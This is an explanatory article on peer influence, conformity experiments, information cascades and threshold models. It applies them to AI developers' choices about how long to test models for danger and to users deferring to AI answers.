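# Peer influence and conformity in high-stakes decisions about AI: what the research shows for users, developers and companies

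## What is peer influence, and what only looks like it?

Peer influence is the effect that people or organisations have on the choices of others in a similar position. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1930s, mostly in small groups, and economists look for it in schools, neighbourhoods and markets. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. People who consult AI systems may conform to the answers they get, much as they conform to other people. The companies that build those systems also watch one another when deciding how much caution is enough. In both cases, it is easy to mistake similar behaviour for copying, because two parties can do the same thing for unrelated reasons.

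Suppose two AI companies each normally spend two months testing a new model for dangerous abilities. One then releases a powerful model after only two weeks of testing, and the other soon cuts its own test to two weeks. Did the second company shorten its test because the first did?

Although the companies and numbers in this example are imaginary, real testers face similar pressure. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power were straining the researchers who evaluate new models. Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside evaluators often worked on the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. An earlier case is even closer to the example. In April 2025 TechBriefly (2025) reported, citing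 unnamed sources, that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but was allowing far less time with a newer model, o3, and attributed the rush to competition. A follow-up in TechBriefly (2025) said the new period was under a week and quoted a reply from OpenAI's head of safety systems, who saw "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

An AI developer is a company that trains and releases AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An operator is an organisation that deploys a model somebody else built, such as a bank that uses one on its customer-service page. A user is a person who types questions to the model. Both companies in the example are developers. Many developers publish a safety framework, which is a set of rules for how they will test models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them.

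Outsiders see little of the testing that AI companies do before releasing a model. In April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the latest Gemini model had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, and that a report with more safety information was still to come. The year before, at a summit in Seoul, Google had promised to disclose what its models can do and to be open about its risk assessments. A competitor with only this public information would have known little beyond the release date, and would have had to guess at the reasoning behind the release.

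### Five explanations of one decision

At least five things could have led the second company to shorten its test:

- It took the rival's short test as evidence that a short test is enough.
- It did not want to look timid.
- Delay now costs it customers, because the rival's model is already on sale.
- A new law or a technical discovery led both companies to make the change.
- It had planned the change anyway.

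A peer effect occurs when the choices of others in a similar position cause one party to change its own. Suppose a company shortens a long test after a rival cuts its own two-month test. This is a peer effect if the company would have kept its long test had the rival done so. That would be true if the company made the cut because it was learning from the rival, worrying about its image or losing customers. If the reason was a law or an old plan, it would have cut the test anyway.

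In the strict sense, peer influence covers only the evidence and the fear of looking timid. In those two cases, the rival's act changes what the company thinks is right or how it expects others to see it. Losing customers falls outside this definition, since the second company could think its rival reckless, care nothing for anyone's opinion, and still shorten the test because waiting has become expensive.

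Researchers do not all draw the line there. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), the economist Charles Manski used a wide definition, which counts an effect whenever a person's tendency to do something varies with how common it is in some group that includes that person. He listed eleven names for this, among them "peer influences", "conformity", "contagion" and "herd behavior", and he included market prices and firms' reactions to their competitors' output as instances. He later complained, in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000), that empirical studies using such terms "commonly fail to define these concepts with any precision". The wide definition suits a statistician who wants to know whether people's behaviour moves together, but it is too coarse for anyone who wants to change that behaviour.

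### Following others because they may be right

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard reworked Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines and separated the two strict forms of peer influence. They defined informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The second company is under informational influence if it reasons that capable people at its rival judged two weeks to be enough and probably had good reason to.

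This is reasonable because, as Manski pointed out, an action can reveal private knowledge, and the rival may have found a better way to test. But the strength of that evidence depends on why the rival acted. Suppose the second company starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that two weeks are enough. Suppose also that a careful rival would cut its test 80 per cent of the time if two weeks were enough, and 20 per cent of the time if they were not. Seeing the cut should then raise the company's estimate to 80 per cent. If the rival were instead desperate to release its product, and would cut the test 90 per cent of the time if two weeks were enough and 70 per cent of the time if they were not, the same cut should raise the estimate to only 56 per cent (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.7). A company that forgets how hurried its rival is will therefore make its estimate far too high.

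Deutsch and Gerard also cautioned that someone who sees that a question is hard for everybody has no reason to trust other people's answers more than their own, unless agreement among several unsure judges seems more reliable than one unsure judge. They had no data to test this. Testing a new kind of AI model is hard for everybody, so one rival's choice should count for less than it would in a settled trade like bridge-building.

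Deutsch and Gerard remarked that informational influence can come from "a measuring or computing machine" in essentially the same way as from a person. Someone who judges one line to be longer may well change their answer when a trusted instrument gives a different result, with no wish to please the instrument. A user who drops a correct answer because an AI system gave a different one may be doing the same thing.

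### Following others to avoid standing out

Normative influence is following others to be accepted or to avoid the bad consequences of being different. Deutsch and Gerard defined it as an influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". Positive expectations are those that lead to good feeling when met and estrangement when not. "Another" could be a group, a single person or oneself, so in principle a single rival can exert this influence.

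In the example, though, the expectations probably come from investors, journalists, possible recruits and the company's own engineers, rather than from the rival, which has no obvious wish to see its competitor speed up. Compared with the rival's quick release, a company that takes four times as long begins to look slow or frightened. This explanation overlaps with the commercial one, because an investor who thinks the company timid may sell its shares, and the embarrassment then has a financial cost. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the company would still mind if its income were safe.

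A Macmillan textbook defines conformity as adjusting one's opinions, judgement or behaviour to match other people or the norms of a group. This definition doesn't specify a motive. Either kind of influence can produce conformity, and Deutsch and Gerard thought that the two usually occur together. The term fits less well when a developer follows a single rival, because one rival is barely a group. It would clearly apply if five of six leading developers had switched to two-week tests and the sixth then joined them.

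### When the rival changes the stakes

Economists call a situation strategically interdependent when one party's best choice depends on what the others choose, whatever it thinks of them. Manski wrote that one party's action can change another's expectations, preferences or constraints, and he included firms and governments as well as people. Learning from a rival changes expectations. He placed conformism under preferences and market competition under constraints, since buyers and sellers together determine what each can afford. The second company's trouble with its customers is mostly a market constraint, because a release date that was commercially viable last month no longer is.

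Commentators on AI often have this pressure in mind. When OpenAI paused in August 2026, its former board member Helen Toner argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, by choice or because they have to. Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), listed market pressure among the things that would decide how long such efforts last. A developer can even include a competitor clause in its safety framework, which makes a commitment depend on what rival developers do.

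However, competition does not have to lead to imitation. If hospitals and banks worried about hastily tested models, the second company might win business by keeping its long test and advertising it. It would then be responding to its rival by doing the opposite, which is not conformity.

### When nobody followed anybody

A common cause is an outside event that affects several parties at once and makes them seem to have copied one another. Manski called the result "correlated effects" and described it as nonsocial. His example was a school where pupils get similar marks because they have the same teachers or similar family backgrounds. Governments can have this effect on AI developers. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model over security concerns, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.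 If officials had made the same request to two developers in one week, both releases would have slipped without either company influencing the other. Some real events are consistent with both peer influence and a common cause. OpenAI's chief executive pledged to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic did, but the company later cited a White House accord, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

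If the common cause is a discovery, the shorter test may be no worse than the longer one. For example, if a new method let both companies find in two weeks what used to take two months, they would each have a good reason to change.

The remaining possibility is that the second company had decided on the change before its rival acted. Release dates are a poor guide to who decided first, because they show only who finished first. A dated internal plan would settle the question, but outsiders rarely see one. Manski also distinguished responses to what others do from responses to what others are like. A developer that hurries because its competitors are rich, whatever tests they run, is responding to their wealth rather than their choices.

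### Going along and being convinced

Two companies under peer influence can behave alike while their staff believe different things. Public compliance means going along with others while keeping one's own view, and private acceptance means changing that view. Suppose the second company's executives tell the public that two weeks is ample. The company has only complied if its testers still think two weeks is too short, but it has accepted the view if they now agree. A company can also be split, as when the chief executive has sincerely changed their mind but the head of safety has not.

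The psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, treated the two as distinct processes with distinct causes. He divided influence into three kinds by motive, and in his account the kind of influence affects when the new behaviour appears. In compliance, people act to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and they keep the behaviour up only while the other party can observe them, directly or indirectly. In internalisation, people adopt a behaviour because it fits their own values, and they keep it up even when nobody is observing them. Between these he placed identification, in which people adopt a behaviour to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. For example, a young company might model itself on the leading developer because it wants to be that sort of company, and its new habit would last as long as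 the leader remained its model.

Informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*. Normative influence can stop at compliance. These pairings are only rough, and Deutsch and Gerard noted that a person may accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree with him. In the same way, a developer can learn from a competitor it dislikes.

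The difference matters for good practices as much as for bad ones. A developer that publishes a safety framework only because other developers have may let it lapse once attention moves elsewhere, while one that became convinced of the framework's value has a reason to keep it.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Anyone who wants the second company to go back to two months of testing has to know why it stopped. If it took the rival's act as evidence that two weeks is enough, better evidence may change its mind. For example, GPT-4's testers found some of its worrying abilities only after two months, according to sources quoted by TechBriefly. That finding would have little effect on a company that already knows its test is too short but is afraid of looking timid. Such a company needs its audience to change, for instance by investors and customers coming to see a long test as a sign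 of competence.

If the company is losing customers, facts and praise won't help much, because it may agree with everything it is told and still be unable to wait while its rival goes ahead. The remedy has to bind the rival too, through a law or an agreement that both sides can check. This is the most demanding remedy, and it would be wasted on a company that had only misread the evidence. If a law caused both companies to change, legislators are the people to persuade. If the company was carrying out its own plan, the argument has to address that plan, since the rival's next move is irrelevant.

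The cause of similar behaviour also determines how far a remedy spreads. Manski illustrated this with a school that tutors some of its pupils. If each pupil's results rise with the school average, the tutoring also helps the other pupils, and their improvement further raises the results of those who were tutored. If pupils' results are alike only because they share teachers, only the tutored pupils benefit. Similarly, persuading one AI developer to lengthen its tests could lead others to do the same if developers influence one another; otherwise, only that company's tests would change. A record of which developers shortened their tests, and when, is consistent with both explanations, so researchers need special methods to tell them apart.

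## When do people follow a group that is wrong, and do higher stakes stop them?

Researchers can get round this problem in a laboratory by controlling what the group does. If they plant a wrong answer in the group, and people who answer correctly when alone start giving it too, the group has caused the change. The psychologist Solomon Asch did this in the 1950s with a task so easy that hardly anyone fails it alone. Nothing depended on the answers, so later researchers offered money for correct ones to see whether people would stop following the group. Many did when the questions were easy. But on hard questions, in the best-known of these experiments, people who could win money followed the group more than people who could not.

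### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the procedure. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom while an experimenter showed them two cards. One card had a single vertical line. The other had three, one of the same length and two that differed from it by between three-quarters of an inch and an inch and three-quarters. The students called out, in seating order, which of the three lines matched the first card's. Only one student was a real participant. The rest were confederates, who pose as participants but follow the experimenter's instructions. They all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds and answered correctly in the other six so that the real participant would keep trusting them.

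The pressure on participants in Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) was gentle. The participant sat in the second-to-last seat, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before he spoke. Asch told the confederates not to argue with the participant, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers.

Asch also had 37 students judge the same lines on their own. Their error rate was under 1 per cent, and 35 of them made no mistakes. Among the 123 participants who faced a unanimous wrong group, the error rate was 36.8 per cent. Individual results in that group varied widely. Over 12 rounds, 29 people made no errors, about half made three or fewer, and six were wrong every time.

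Asch interviewed participants afterwards. Some of those who had yielded most said they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", which is informational influence. Others went along so as "not to spoil your results", or because they took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves and wanted to hide it. Those motives are closer to normative influence. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but still went along. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to distrust people's own accounts of whether a group has influenced them.

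### Three opponents and one ally

Asch then varied the number of confederates. Participants gave wrong answers 3.6 per cent of the time with one confederate, 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three. Adding more changed the rate little, to 37.1 per cent with seven and 31.2 per cent with fifteen. If panels of AI advisers affect people in the same way, three models that agree would have most of the influence that a much larger panel could have.

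Conformity may keep rising as the majority grows beyond three people. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 133 experiments that used Asch's task. In the American experiments, conformity rose with the size of the majority, and a curve that levels off fitted the results no better than a straight line.

Breaking the group's unanimity had a larger effect on errors than shrinking the group from fifteen people to four. When Asch gave participants an ally who answered correctly, they made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. They felt warmly towards the ally and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had resisted the group.

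To find out whether the ally had helped by being right or simply by disagreeing, Asch tested dissenters who were also wrong, and found that they too could help participants say what they saw. When the dissenter's answer was even further from the truth than the majority's, participants' errors fell to 9 per cent. When it lay between the truth and the majority's answer, errors fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were small.

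But the ally's support is easy to lose. In one version, he answered correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 participants were completely independent of the majority. He then changed sides, and the participants began to err about as often as people who had never had an ally. In another version he left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less. Asch thought the desertion itself caused some of the increase in errors.

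### Answering in private

Most of Asch's participants had to answer aloud in front of the people they disagreed with. In a variation with 14 participants, Asch let them write their answers down while the confederates still answered aloud. The error rate was 12.5 per cent, about a third of the rate when participants answered aloud. The written answers were not wholly private, since all but one participant assumed the experimenter would compare them with the majority's.

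Deutsch and Gerard, whose distinction between informational and normative influence is used throughout this research, tested the effect of privacy more thoroughly with 101 students at New York University. In one condition, the participant sat with three confederates, much as in Asch's experiment. In another, partitions separated four real participants, who answered by pressing buttons and saw lights on a panel that supposedly showed the others' answers. Everyone judged 36 sets of lines, and the others were wrong about 24 of them. Participants made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions.

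Answering privately reduced errors by only about a sixth. The reduction may have been small because some participants did not understand that their answers were anonymous. But people behind partitions still made more errors than people who judged alone, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that these participants were treating the others' answers as evidence about the lines.

Writing an answer down first made a much larger difference. Behind the partitions, people who noted their judgement on an erasable pad before seeing the others' answers made an average of 3.90 errors, compared with 1.37 for those who wrote it on an unsigned sheet of paper that the researchers had promised not to collect. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the second group did not fully believe the promise and felt publicly committed to what they had written. Either way, the order in which people form and hear opinions matters,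 including on committees.

Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between experiments in which the majority would learn the participant's answer and those in which it would not, so the evidence on secrecy is mixed. A secret ballot can spare voters embarrassment, but they can still follow a group they believe is well informed.

### Other countries and later decades

Asch studied young American men at three colleges, and some psychologists have wondered whether his results reflected the McCarthy era. Bond and Smith collected 133 experiments from 17 countries, involving 4,627 people. On average, participants gave the group's wrong answer 29 per cent of the time, though individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. The experiments that copied Asch most closely averaged 25 per cent, which was lower than Asch's own result. In the United States, conformity declined steadily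 after the 1950s.

Conformity was higher in collectivist countries, where people tend to put the goals of their family or work group before their own, and these cultural differences mattered more than the size of the group. Bond and Smith warned against reading this as weakness, because where people value harmony, someone who agrees in public and disagrees in private may be showing tact. The sample was also lopsided, with 97 of the 133 experiments conducted in the United States.

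Recent experiments still find this effect. In 2021 Franzen and Mader, two sociologists at the University of Bern, recruited 210 people on campus and seated each with five confederates (*The power of social influence*). Without payment for correct answers, participants gave the group's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, a public catalogue of replications, lists this experiment as a successful replication, along with one from Bosnia and Herzegovina in which the rate was 35.4 per cent.

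### Most of the answers were right

The same results support a more optimistic reading. Participants under pressure gave the correct answer 63 per cent of the time, and Asch himself wrote that the facts they were judging had been more decisive than the majority. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, a researcher named Griggs surveyed 20 textbooks. Sixteen mentioned that about three-quarters of participants went along with the group at least once, but none mentioned that 95 per cent defied it at least once.

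This objection is correct about the line experiments, and anyone who cites Asch to prove that people blindly follow the group has misread him. But it is less reassuring when a single mistake can do serious harm, because three-quarters of the participants gave the group's wrong answer at least once in about 20 minutes, even though they could see the lines for themselves and the group neither argued with them nor threatened them.

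Participants also resisted the group better when they could see the lines. When Deutsch and Gerard removed the lines before anyone answered, participants made an average of 2.60 errors, versus 2.20 when the lines stayed in view. The difference was small, but participants who began with the lines removed also made more errors overall. Bond and Smith likewise found more conformity in American experiments where the group's answer was closer to the truth, and so harder to dismiss.

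Franzen and Mader also asked participants five political questions, which, unlike the line task, have no answer that people can check by looking. One was whether trade unions in Switzerland should have more power. At random, some participants heard all the confederates say yes and others heard them all say no. When the group favoured more power for the unions, 72 per cent of participants favoured it too, compared with 29 per cent when the group opposed it. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

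Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and compare it with the 33 per cent for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The figure for lines is the share of answers that were wrong, while the political figure is the difference in answers between people pushed one way and people pushed the other. The effect of a single push, compared with answering alone, may therefore be about half as large. That is still a big effect for a group of strangers who offered no arguments.

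Students may be unusually easy to sway because many have yet to settle their opinions, so Franzen and Wöhner, in *The Limits of Conformity*, recruited 201 people from the general population of Bern. These participants conformed almost as much as students had. They conformed less as the political statements became more extreme, and more when the confederates were well dressed and had prestigious jobs. The effect of status fits both kinds of influence, since high status can make people seem better informed and their approval more desirable.

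### When accuracy pays

One weakness of Asch's experiments is that participants lost nothing by answering wrongly. Franzen and Mader promised about half of their participants one Swiss franc for every correct judgement of the lines, on top of the 20 francs that everyone received. Errors fell from 33 per cent without the reward to 25 per cent with it. A franc is a small sum, and larger rewards might have reduced errors further.

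Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, had already shown that the effect of a reward can depend on how hard the question is. Ninety participants acted as eyewitnesses, picking a man out of a line-up and describing male figures they had seen. Each answered alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. The researchers made the task easy for some and hard for others. They told some participants that the study was only a pilot, and others that the police and courts would use the results and that the most accurate 12 per cent would win $20.

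This produced four groups of just over twenty people each. The table shows the percentage of critical rounds in which participants gave the confederates' wrong answer.

| Task | Accuracy unimportant | Accuracy important, with a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 16% |
| Hard | 35% | 51% |

When accuracy was unimportant, people conformed about as often on the hard task as on the easy one. Raising the stakes halved conformity on the easy task and increased it by nearly half on the hard one.

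The two kinds of influence explain why. On an easy task, participants know the answer and would give a different one mainly to avoid an awkward moment. A prize gives them a reason to accept the awkwardness, so higher stakes weaken normative influence. On a hard task, participants don't know the answer, and a prize makes them want it more. Two people who agree look like the best clue available, so higher stakes strengthen informational influence. The difficulty of the question determines which change matters more.

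Copying others can be the sensible choice. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a participant and two other people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging it correctly. The participant favours the first answer and the other two favour the second. If all three judged independently, the second answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right (0.144 / (0.144 + 0.096)), so a participant who wants the prize should switch. If one of the pair merely repeated what the other said, their two opinions count as one, and both answers are equally likely to be right.

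On an easy task, however, a participant who is 99 per cent sure, and who thinks each of the two others is right 80 per cent of the time, should give the pair only about a 14 per cent chance of being right. Asch's participants were in roughly this position. Participants in Baron and colleagues' hard task had a better reason to switch, but the people they copied were not giving honest opinions.

### How well does the reversal hold up?

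Baron and colleagues replicated the increase on hard tasks in a second experiment. There is little evidence from other laboratories, and Franzen and Mader, who reviewed it, judged it inconclusive. In an online study by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 people answered 60 trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer to each. They chose that answer more often when a correct response could earn them money. This is consistent with the hard-task result, but the most popular answer to a trivia question is often right, so following it is not necessarily a mistake.

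Other results suggest the opposite. Andersson and colleagues reported that paying individuals for accuracy reduced conformity when they predicted stock prices, surely a hard task. Fujita and Mori found that individual rewards abolished conformity on Asch's lines, but only ten people were in the relevant condition. Franzen and Mader saw their result as a reason to doubt that rewards increase conformity. Some of their lines were harder to tell apart than others, but all stayed in plain view, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens when people cannot see the answer.

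The evidence that conformity drops on easy tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it rises on hard ones. The rise has a convincing explanation and some independent support, but it needs a large, direct replication.

A reward for accuracy can also increase errors when the whole group shares it. In another version of the experiment with partitions, Deutsch and Gerard told participants that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that every member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. The lines were as easy as before, but average errors more than doubled, from 5.92 to 12.47 out of 24. Seven of the 15 participants said, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others.

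These participants' loyalty to their group led them to agree with a wrong answer, which made the group less likely to win. Colleagues whose bonuses depend on the same company's success may also feel inclined to agree out of loyalty. However, the evidence on shared rewards is mixed. In an estimation task that Bazazi and colleagues ran, people conformed more when they were paid individually than when they were paid as a group.

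### Following a friend with real money

In *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (2014), Leonardo Bursztyn, Florian Ederer and colleagues studied a financial decision with much more at stake than a $20 prize. They worked with a brokerage in Brazil that offered its clients a new investment with a minimum purchase of 2,000 reais, then worth more than $1,000. The clients were pairs of people who knew each other, such as friends or relatives.

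The brokerage first made the offer to one member of each pair. If that person wanted to buy, a lottery decided whether the purchase went through. The brokerage then made the same offer to the other member, under one of three conditions:

- Some heard nothing about their friend's decision, and 42 per cent of them bought.
- Some heard that their friend had wanted the investment but had lost the lottery, and 71 per cent bought.
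- Some heard that their friend had wanted it and now owned it, and 93 per cent bought.

The lottery decided who heard what, so friends were equally similar in all three groups. The differences between the groups therefore can't be due to friends having similar incomes and tastes, which might lead them to buy the same things without influencing each other. The rise from 42 to 71 per cent must come from learning that the friend had judged the investment worth buying. The further rise to 93 per cent comes from the friend owning it, which could make people want to keep up or to share the experience.

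Learning had the strongest effect when the first investor understood finance well and the second did not, as one would expect if people were looking for information. The experiment did not plant a wrong answer, and buying may have been a good decision, so it cannot show how often people follow others into a mistake. It does show that a friend's choice still influenced investors when they could lose real money.

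### Choices that are both hard and grave

The AI developer that must decide whether two weeks are enough to test a new model faces a hard question, and a mistake could do great harm. If the pattern that Baron and colleagues found holds outside the laboratory, the high stakes should make the testers less willing to say something they know to be false. The stakes should also make the testers rely more on what other developers have done, because they don't know the answer and badly want to. This influence should be strongest when several respected developers have made the same choice and none has publicly made a different one.

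This is a prediction from experiments with much smaller stakes, none of which put lives at risk. Most of the participants were students who had to answer within moments, and those who judged lines could not measure them. A company deciding on a safety test can usually gather more evidence, which is more worth gathering when the stakes are higher. That evidence could make a hard question easier, and on easier questions high stakes seem to protect people from following a wrong group. The risk of following one is greatest when people must decide before they can get better evidence and the only new information they have is what others chose.

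## How do choices spread from one person or organisation to the next?

Asch told his confederates to give wrong answers. Outside the laboratory, the people a newcomer copies may have copied someone else, who may have had little evidence. Economists and sociologists have built simple models of how such chains start and stop. In these models, a whole population can settle on a bad choice even though everyone reasons well, and one person's attitude can decide whether a hundred people act or only one.

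### Two early choices can settle the rest

Suppose hospitals decide, one after another, whether to adopt a new AI tool for reading X-rays. The tool is either better or worse than their current method, and at the outset both are equally likely. Each hospital runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. It can see what earlier hospitals decided, but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own trial.

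The first hospital has only its own trial to go on, so it adopts the tool if that trial went well. Suppose it adopts the tool. The second hospital can then infer that the first trial went well. If its own trial also went well, it adopts the tool too. If its own trial went badly, the evidence is balanced, so it follows its own trial and rejects the tool. Either way, onlookers can tell from its choice how the second trial went.

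Suppose both hospitals adopted the tool and the third hospital's trial goes badly. The third hospital knows of two good results and one bad one. The bad result cancels one of the good ones, which leaves a 70 per cent chance that the tool is better (0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063)). The third hospital should therefore adopt the tool despite its own trial. It would also have adopted after a good trial, so the fourth hospital learns nothing from its decision. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, and so is every hospital after it.

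The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year. In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those before them. Each hospital does what is best for its own patients, but because it copies the others, its choice doesn't reveal its own trial result to the hospitals that follow.

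The first two trials are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases they disagree, the two decisions cancel out, and the third hospital decides as if it were the first. This repeats until a pair agrees, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 per cent. That figure stays the same however many hospitals follow. By the time ten have decided, there is almost a 99 per cent chance that a cascade has begun.

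If the hospitals published their trial results, each newcomer could follow the majority of the trials so far. With five trials, that majority would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time, so five hospitals that share their results are about as reliable as a thousand in a cascade. The error rate would fall to 8 per cent with eleven trials, under 2 per cent with 25 and less than one in 10,000 with 101.

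The 15.5 per cent figure depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. In the original model they toss a coin, and the cascade is then wrong about 24.7 per cent of the time, because the second hospital may have adopted the tool on a coin toss after a bad trial. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, shows that people who come later make better decisions if the second person is slightly overconfident and always follows their own evidence instead of tossing a coin.

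A slightly better-informed leader can do harm. If everyone knows that the first hospital's trial is right 71 per cent of the time and all the others 70 per cent, the second hospital should copy the first whatever its own trial shows, and so should the rest. The whole cascade then depends on one trial and is wrong 29 per cent of the time. According to the 2021 survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted from least to most senior, which kept the juniors from simply deferring to the most respected judge.

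Cascades also depend on people having only a few options to choose from. If each hospital could use the tool for any share of its X-rays, the exact share would reflect the strength of its evidence. Later hospitals could infer that evidence from the share, so a cascade usually would not form. Banerjee's model is an exception. People in it can choose any point on a line, but only one point earns a reward, so they copy a promising choice exactly or not at all. A developer can vary the length of a safety test by single days, so the exact length it chooses could reveal more than a yes or no would, provided its rivals can see it.

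### Cascades in the laboratory and outside it

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. Participants did not know which urn the experimenters were using. One at a time, they saw a private draw from it and publicly predicted which urn it was, earning money if they were right. When the early predictions favoured one urn, it was rational for later participants to follow them regardless of their own draw, and in most such rounds a cascade formed.

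Participants in that experiment earned money for being right, so they had no financial reason to agree with one another. Hung and Plott (2001) repeated it in *Information Cascades* and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, as some real proceedings do. They too observed substantial cascades.

Experience does not seem to stop people from copying others. The 2021 survey cites an experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information. It also cites a study by Zhang of patients waiting for a kidney transplant, who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. Someone who sees only the refusals cannot tell whether the earlier patients' reasons apply to anyone else.

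### Why a cascade breaks easily

In the model, a cascade can last for ever if nothing new happens, but it never grows stronger. After a thousand hospitals have adopted the tool, their decisions still reveal only two good trials. Suppose a university then publishes one bad trial, no more reliable than a hospital's own. A hospital whose own trial also goes badly now has two good results and two bad, so it follows its own trial and rejects the tool. Hospitals are using their own evidence again, so onlookers can learn from their decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that if hospitals settle ties by tossing a coin, even slightly weaker public evidence is enough to break the cascade.

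The next cascade may be wrong too, but regular public evidence makes that less likely. In one of their calculations, a thousand people decide in turn, and each person's private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. The group ends up in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time if no public evidence arrives, 86 per cent if one public result arrives on average, and 98 per cent if ten do.

A village in New Mexico may have gone through such a reversal. In 1945 none of its 84 growers planted a new hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1947, 60 per cent did. Two years later the figure had fallen to 3 per cent, because the villagers decided the hybrid tasted worse. Bikhchandani and his co-authors offer this as a possible wrong cascade that corrected itself. But the growers could taste the maize, so their own experience of eating it might explain the change without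 any cascade.

By contrast, when conformity comes from fear of punishment, or from the advantages of using the same system as everyone else, each new follower makes it harder to break. How easily a pattern breaks is therefore a clue to its cause, but an imperfect one, because people can misjudge how much evidence a long run of agreement provides. Many of Asch's participants suspected that the others were only following the first speaker, and went along anyway. Anyone who counts a thousand copied decisions as a thousand separate opinions will dismiss one bad trial, so a real cascade may last longer than the model predicts.

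### One person can stop a crowd

People also follow others because the risks of acting depend on how many others are doing it. A rioter will probably be arrested if alone, but probably not if hundreds of others are rioting too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

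Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first.

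The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe one as "a crowd of radicals" and the other as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker. He concluded that it is risky to use a group's behaviour to infer what its members want. He modelled the process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are at or below r(t). The process stops when the two shares are equal.

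The same arithmetic applies to five imaginary AI developers that each test new models for two months. A company's threshold is the number of rivals that must shorten their tests before it shortens its own.

| Thresholds of the five companies | Average threshold | Companies that shorten their tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

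In the second row, one company has become slightly more cautious, and four companies keep their long tests. In the third row, a different company has become more cautious by the same amount, and only two keep theirs. The companies in the last row are on average the readiest to cut their tests, but none will go first. Someone who wants the companies in the first row to keep their tests long would therefore do best to persuade the one that would cut first. If its threshold rose from 0 to 1, no company would start cutting and all five tests would stay long. If that company won't listen, the next best choice is the one that would cut second, since persuading it would keep four tests long. Persuading the most reluctant company would preserve only that company's test. The model applies equally to good practices, so five companies that would all gladly lengthen their tests after one rival did could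 wait for each other indefinitely.

Real people and companies do not have such exact thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 people drawn at random from a population with an average threshold of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached almost full participation. They then gave each person a small chance of joining too early or holding back too long. Nearly every group now reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined early and raised the number of participants to the next person's threshold.

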